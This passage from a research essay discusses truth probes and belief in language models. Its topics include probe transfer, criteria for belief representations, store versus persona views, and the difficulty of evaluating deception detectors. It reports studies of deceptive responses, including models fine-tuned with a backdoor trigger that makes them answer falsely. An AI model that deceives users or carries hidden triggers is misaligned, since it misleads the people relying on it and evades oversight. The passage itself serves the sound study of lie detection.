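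Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is partly expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes is trained on that data and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate with its scores will also do well. The weighted cosine helps explain transfer, but it can't predict transfer to a new domain without labels from that domain.

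In the result about Darwin's errors, the cosine of −0.003 between the truth and endorsement directions is an ordinary cosine, so it doesn't show that the two probes' scores are unrelated. The truth probe's similar scores for the two kinds of falsehood are better evidence that they are.

### One probe for all the data

Although probes trained on one kind of truth failed on the two kinds of dishonesty, a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions that range from one that works almost everywhere to others that work for only one kind of truth, and that a probe fitted to one dataset finds a mixture of these. They extracted directions at both extremes. To find the most specific ones, they removed the general directions and fitted probes to what remained. Each of these probes worked on its own kind of truth and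 was near chance on the rest.

The general direction had little effect on the model's answers. Adding a multiple of it to the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama slightly weakened the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones, with an average change of −0.07 on a logarithmic scale. Most of the specific directions slightly strengthened that preference, with an average change of +0.05.

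The labels in the other dataset where transfer failed make it doubtful that the general direction should count as a truth direction. In that dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods. A probe trained on these labels scored only 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Adding this dataset to the training data teaches the joint probe to follow what the user expects whenever that differs from the truth.

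Von Klinski and colleagues did the reverse when they repaired their probe, labelling answers by the facts even when the prompt required a false answer. Both groups used Llama 3.3 70B and found a linear probe that fits their own labels well. If a model instructed to pretend to be dishonest outputs "Paris is in France", the joint probe should classify the statement as a lie, while the repaired probe should classify it as true.

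## When an internal state counts as the model's own belief

The joint probe and the repaired probe each fit their own labels well, so their accuracy can't show which of them, if either, reads what the model believes. The answer depends on what would count as a belief in a language model.

Economists can measure a person's confidence by paying for it. Under the Brier rule, someone who announces a probability $x$ for a claim receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false. If their real confidence is $p$, they expect to receive

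$$p\big[1-(1-x)^2\big] + (1-p)\big[1-x^2\big]$$

which is largest at $x = p$, so it pays to be honest. A language model can't collect the money, and it's unclear that it would care about it. On the other hand, researchers can read and edit every number inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for belief in the activations. They want an internal mark for true and false sentences that the model draws on when it computes its output.

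### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Some of the examples in the table are theirs.

| Criterion | What it requires | A probe that would pass | A probe that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right readings on settled facts that the model should have learned | Ranks true statements about cities above false ones | Does no better than guessing on them |
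| Coherence | Readings that fit together logically and survive rewording | Scores "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup" | Rates "penguins can fly" and "penguins cannot fly" both true |
| Uniformity | One way of reading that works for every subject | Fitted on number comparisons, also sorts translations | Needs its direction reversed when the subject changes from cities to plants |
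| Use | A state that the model relies on, in the way one relies on a belief | Pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards false makes the model call the $75 record player the cheaper one | Sorts statements perfectly, but pushing along its direction changes no answer |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though people hold false beliefs. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before working out where the speaker is wrong about monetary policy. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, because a model trained on misleading text could be reasonable and wrong, but reasonableness is much harder to test. But a test of accuracy can include only settled claims, and on those, truth coincides with properties such as "true and easy to verify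 online", which is the aliasing problem again.

Testing a probe for coherence doesn't require knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Early probes failed on negated sentences. A perfectly coherent probe might still be reading the opinions of most Westerners rather than the model's own beliefs.

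Uniformity matters for the chakras conversation, where the probe's readings reversed on only one topic. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if the direction flips with the subject, the model is using a different code for that subject. The reversal could therefore mean either that the model's code for truth flipped on that topic while its belief stayed the same, or that its belief changed while the code stayed the same, and the probe's output is identical in both cases.

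The use criterion could in principle distinguish them, because changing a belief should affect whatever depends on it, but it is the hardest criterion to test. Marks and Tegmark showed that their direction shifts a model's TRUE/FALSE judgement, which Herrmann and Levinstein accept as evidence. But a direction that controlled only the choice between those two words would pass the same test without affecting which record player the model recommends. The expected effect also depends on what else shapes the output, since a truthful speaker and a deceiver both benefit from accurate beliefs but say different things.

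*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, July 2026) tested models against all four criteria, using linear probes on full activations and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, but their coherence was only moderate. Training on diverse data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains, which supports uniformity. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports use. The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

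The uniformity finding resembles the result for Ying and colleagues' joint probe, which also worked on every dataset it was trained on. It shows that one direction can work across many domains when the training data cover them, which is a weaker result than a direction learned from one domain working in all of them.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to matching internal states to everyday notions such as belief, because they consider these methods too fragile without a grounding in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein had argued that a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs, partly because models did no long-term planning. That argument is weaker for models that act as agents and leave a long record of choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studies behaviour and finds that the outputs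 of highly capable models are coherent enough to predict from an underlying belief state, while those of early models often are not. It makes no claim about whether that state is really a belief.

### How a belief should change during a conversation

The four criteria apply at a single moment. They don't say how a model's beliefs before a conversation should relate to its beliefs afterwards, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave that question open. The standard account of rational belief change is conditionalisation. If someone's probabilities are $P_0$ and they learn $E$ and nothing more, their new probabilities should be $P_1(H) = P_0(H \mid E)$. In terms of odds,

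$$\frac{P_1(H)}{P_1(\text{not } H)} = \frac{P_0(H)}{P_0(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P_0(E \mid H)}{P_0(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if $H$ is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that a mayor is in office are 49 to 1, and a newspaper then reports her resignation. If such a report is 500 times as likely when she has resigned, the odds fall to 49 to 500, or about a 9% chance that she is still in office. A probe reading that fell this far would match a sensible update.

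Suppose the odds that chakras have spiritual power are 1 to 49, and let $E$ be a conversation in which an assistant praises chakras. Such conversations are about as likely whether or not chakras have any power, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly move. But the conversation is strong evidence about what the speaker believes. If it is 1,000 times more likely to come from a speaker who believes in chakras than from one who doesn't, odds of 1 to 49 that the speaker believes in them become 1,000 to 49, or about 95%. So a model could update correctly on the conversation while the output of a probe that reads the speaker's view reverses.

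Experiments on how models update have mostly measured their outputs. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, elicited the quantities in the odds formula in separate conversations and found that larger models' updates fit the formula better. But in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026), size alone did not make beliefs more consistent, though further training on code and mathematics did. *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It* (2026) tested 16 models on prompts that express a belief about a known fact and found that larger and instruction-tuned models tended to follow the context less.

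This last result seems to conflict with two findings from probes. Instruction tuning made probe readings on OLMo depend more on the premises in the prompt, and the largest Gemma 3 model tested showed the clearest reversals. The experiments used different prompts and measured different things, so they don't show that probes and outputs respond differently to model size. Still, they make it risky to infer from a model's resistance to a single stated opinion that its activations will be stable over a long conversation.

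### A stable store or a succession of personas

One view, which I'll call the store view, is that a model has a stable body of knowledge and draws on it in any role it plays. On this view, a good truth probe reads that knowledge regardless of what the model is saying.

One argument that a model has its own beliefs is that it can share knowledge across the characters it writes. A model that writes as Darwin, a tabloid astrologer and a chemistry teacher needs to represent London as a city in England for all three, and storing that once takes less capacity than storing it for each character. To write a convincing character with false beliefs, the model also has to keep track of what the character gets wrong.

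Some writers, including Shanahan, have argued that a system trained only to predict text doesn't really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and people track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. The experiments also give the store view some support. Probes with the right training data recovered the truth from quirky models and from models deceiving a rival, and having a model role-play a historical figure barely raised the probe readings for that figure's false beliefs.

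The opposing persona view holds that a model always speaks as some character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds set it out in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and at the end the model names an object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A human player would have had one object in mind throughout, while the model had only a range of characters consistent with the text so far, each with its own object.

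The Persona Selection Model, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2026, applies a similar idea to chat assistants. Learning to predict text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, the assistant character answers even a plain question with no other context, so the model's "own" belief is at most the assistant's. Von Klinski and colleagues define "default belief" in much this way. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tie belief more closely to context in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, where they treat beliefs as internal representations that arise in response to a given input.

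The table shows what each view predicts when a model's answers conflict.

| Situation | Store view | Persona view |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers "No", and the same model in a role answers "Yes" | At most one answer expresses the model's belief | Two characters have different views, so there is no contradiction to explain |
| A probe fitted to the facts across many roles reads a new role | It recovers the answer that the model has stored | It works only if the model still represents the facts, or the assistant's view, while in the role |
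| The assistant gets a question wrong, and the model gets it right when writing as an expert | The model had the knowledge all along | The expert knows the answer and the assistant does not |

In the last row, whether the model knows the expert's answer depends on the definition of knowledge. If a model's own knowledge is whatever it represents in answer to the bare question, then the model doesn't know the expert's answer, even though it can produce it.

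The two views can also be combined, with one store of facts and a separate mechanism that selects which perspective to express. Steele and colleagues found this for characters in two-sentence stories, but not for a model that is itself speaking as a character. For common facts, the evidence favors the store view, since their probe readings stay the same under most roles. The persona view seems stronger for questions about the speaker, such as whether it has feelings, because a stored answer would probably have to be about a particular character.

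### Labelling a lie when the belief may have changed

Researchers need examples of both lies and honest answers to test a lie detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as either. A lie, as usually defined, requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, so the label depends on what the model believes, which nobody has established.

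Suppose a model prompted to be a flat-earther says the Earth is flat. On the store view, the model has the information that the Earth is round, so the answer is either a lie or a performance, depending on whether the user knows about the role-play. On the persona view, it is the character's sincere answer. A detector that flags the answer would be right on the store view and wrong on the persona view. Von Klinski and colleagues' rule, which counts such answers as lies, avoids the problem but changes the meaning of "lie".

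Labelling responses by intent instead of belief doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had a language model read each question, reasoning trace and answer, and flag attempts to mislead someone. This judge caught 89% of the responses that human annotators called deceptive. The researchers then gave the same written rubric to three other language models. On 600 responses, the original judge agreed with them 82%, 80% and 70% of the time, where a coin toss would agree about half the time. The closest pair among the other three agreed on 90%.

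### Probes that disagree with the output without any concealment

When a truth probe contradicts a model's output, the model may appear to be lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined such disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models from 2019 and 2021. It compared the model's probability for each answer with a linear probe's estimate, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe each were.

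Suppose a model has almost no information about a question, but its output gives "yes" a probability of 90%, while the probe gives "no" 55%. They disagree because the output is overconfident, not because the model is hiding anything. The probe is better calibrated: its probabilities are closer to how often it is right. Liu and colleagues call this kind of disagreement confabulation. They use "deception", in quotation marks, only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and they don't claim that the model intends to deceive.

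The table gives accuracy in percent on yes-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and true or false assertions (CREAK). The last column is a weighted average of the two estimates.

| Model and dataset | Output | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| GPT-J, BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| GPT2-XL, SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-J, SciQ | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
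| GPT2-XL, CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| GPT-J, CREAK | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Confident contradictions were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. On the science questions, combining the probe with the model's output beat the probe alone because each method was better on different questions. If the probe read everything the model knew, adding the output shouldn't have helped.

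The probes also had the advantage of training on many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. They used one prompt format per experiment and think that better prompts might change the results. These results are weak evidence about how often current models mislead, but they show that a disagreement between a probe and a model's output isn't evidence of concealment until one has ruled out poor calibration.

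### Scoring an answer in a fresh context

Another way to check an answer is to ask the model about it again in a new context. Asad and colleagues showed a model the original question and its own final answer, without the original instructions, its reasoning or any earlier confidence report. The model then rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from 0.05 to 0.95.

Two test sets put models under pressure without asking for falsehoods. DeceptionBench has scenarios with conflicting motives, and the MASK items concern known facts and disinformation. The table gives average ratings in the original and fresh contexts, for responses the judge flagged as deceptive and for the rest.

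| Test set and model | Flagged, original | Flagged, fresh | Not flagged, original | Not flagged, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, Qwen3-32B | 0.359 | 0.464 | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| DeceptionBench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.585 | 0.555 | 0.794 | 0.813 |
| DeceptionBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.776 | 0.559 | 0.759 | 0.746 |
| MASK, Qwen3-32B | 0.248 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.770 |
| MASK, GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.230 | 0.285 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

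In the fresh context, flagged answers still got much lower ratings than the others, so the original prompt can't be the only reason for the low ratings. Ratings also stayed low when the instructions had asked for a false answer. On a set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen and GPT-OSS rated their instructed falsehoods between 0.050 and 0.054 in the fresh context, almost the lowest possible score.

The original ratings were still sensitive to the instructions. When Qwen was instructed to answer incorrectly, some of its answers were not flagged, for example because it had refused or had described the answer as incorrect. Depending on the test, these answers had average ratings of 0.06 to 0.57 in the original context and 0.47 to 0.94 in the fresh one. A low rating can therefore partly reflect the instruction, which re-scoring is meant to expose.

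The check can't establish what the model represented while it was writing. The model can see the answer in the fresh context, so it may just be noticing a flaw that any careful reader would notice, as it might in someone else's answer. The GPT-OSS row fits this reading, although it rests on only 23 flagged responses. Asad and colleagues also fitted probes to Qwen's activations that could recover whether a response was deceptive (AUROC 0.92 to 0.96), but they found no evidence that this signal was active during generation.

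A rating made in a fresh context also still depends on that context. On the persona view, removing the role brings back the default assistant, so the rating is the assistant's opinion of what another character said. The assistant would give a low score to both a flat-earther's sincere answer and a liar's answer. On the store view, the rating is closer to what we want, but it is still a report by the model, and Asad and colleagues say that such reports don't verify an internal belief.

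Asking is also an unreliable method in some models. For GLM, Asad and colleagues also measured the probability of "True" against "False" as the next word. This probability averaged between 0.565 and 0.890 on flagged answers, while the model's ratings of the same answers averaged between 0.166 and 0.555.

A model may also give its false answers high ratings. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer yes-no questions falsely when the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. In the original context, the versions of Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B triggered by a female name gave their false answers average ratings of 0.844 and 0.866. For Qwen, neither the ratings nor the token probabilities separated false answers from correct ones better than chance.

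These models come from a collection made for testing lie detectors, but by their own reports they aren't lying. As in Cooney and colleagues' example of the green sky, the training may have installed a new belief or only a reflex. The name may also cue a character with different beliefs. Re-scoring in a fresh context might not settle this, because that context repeats the question, which may include the name. A better test, which worked on Bob, would be to fit a probe on the middle layers using prompts without the name, then check whether it still gives the right answer when the name appears.
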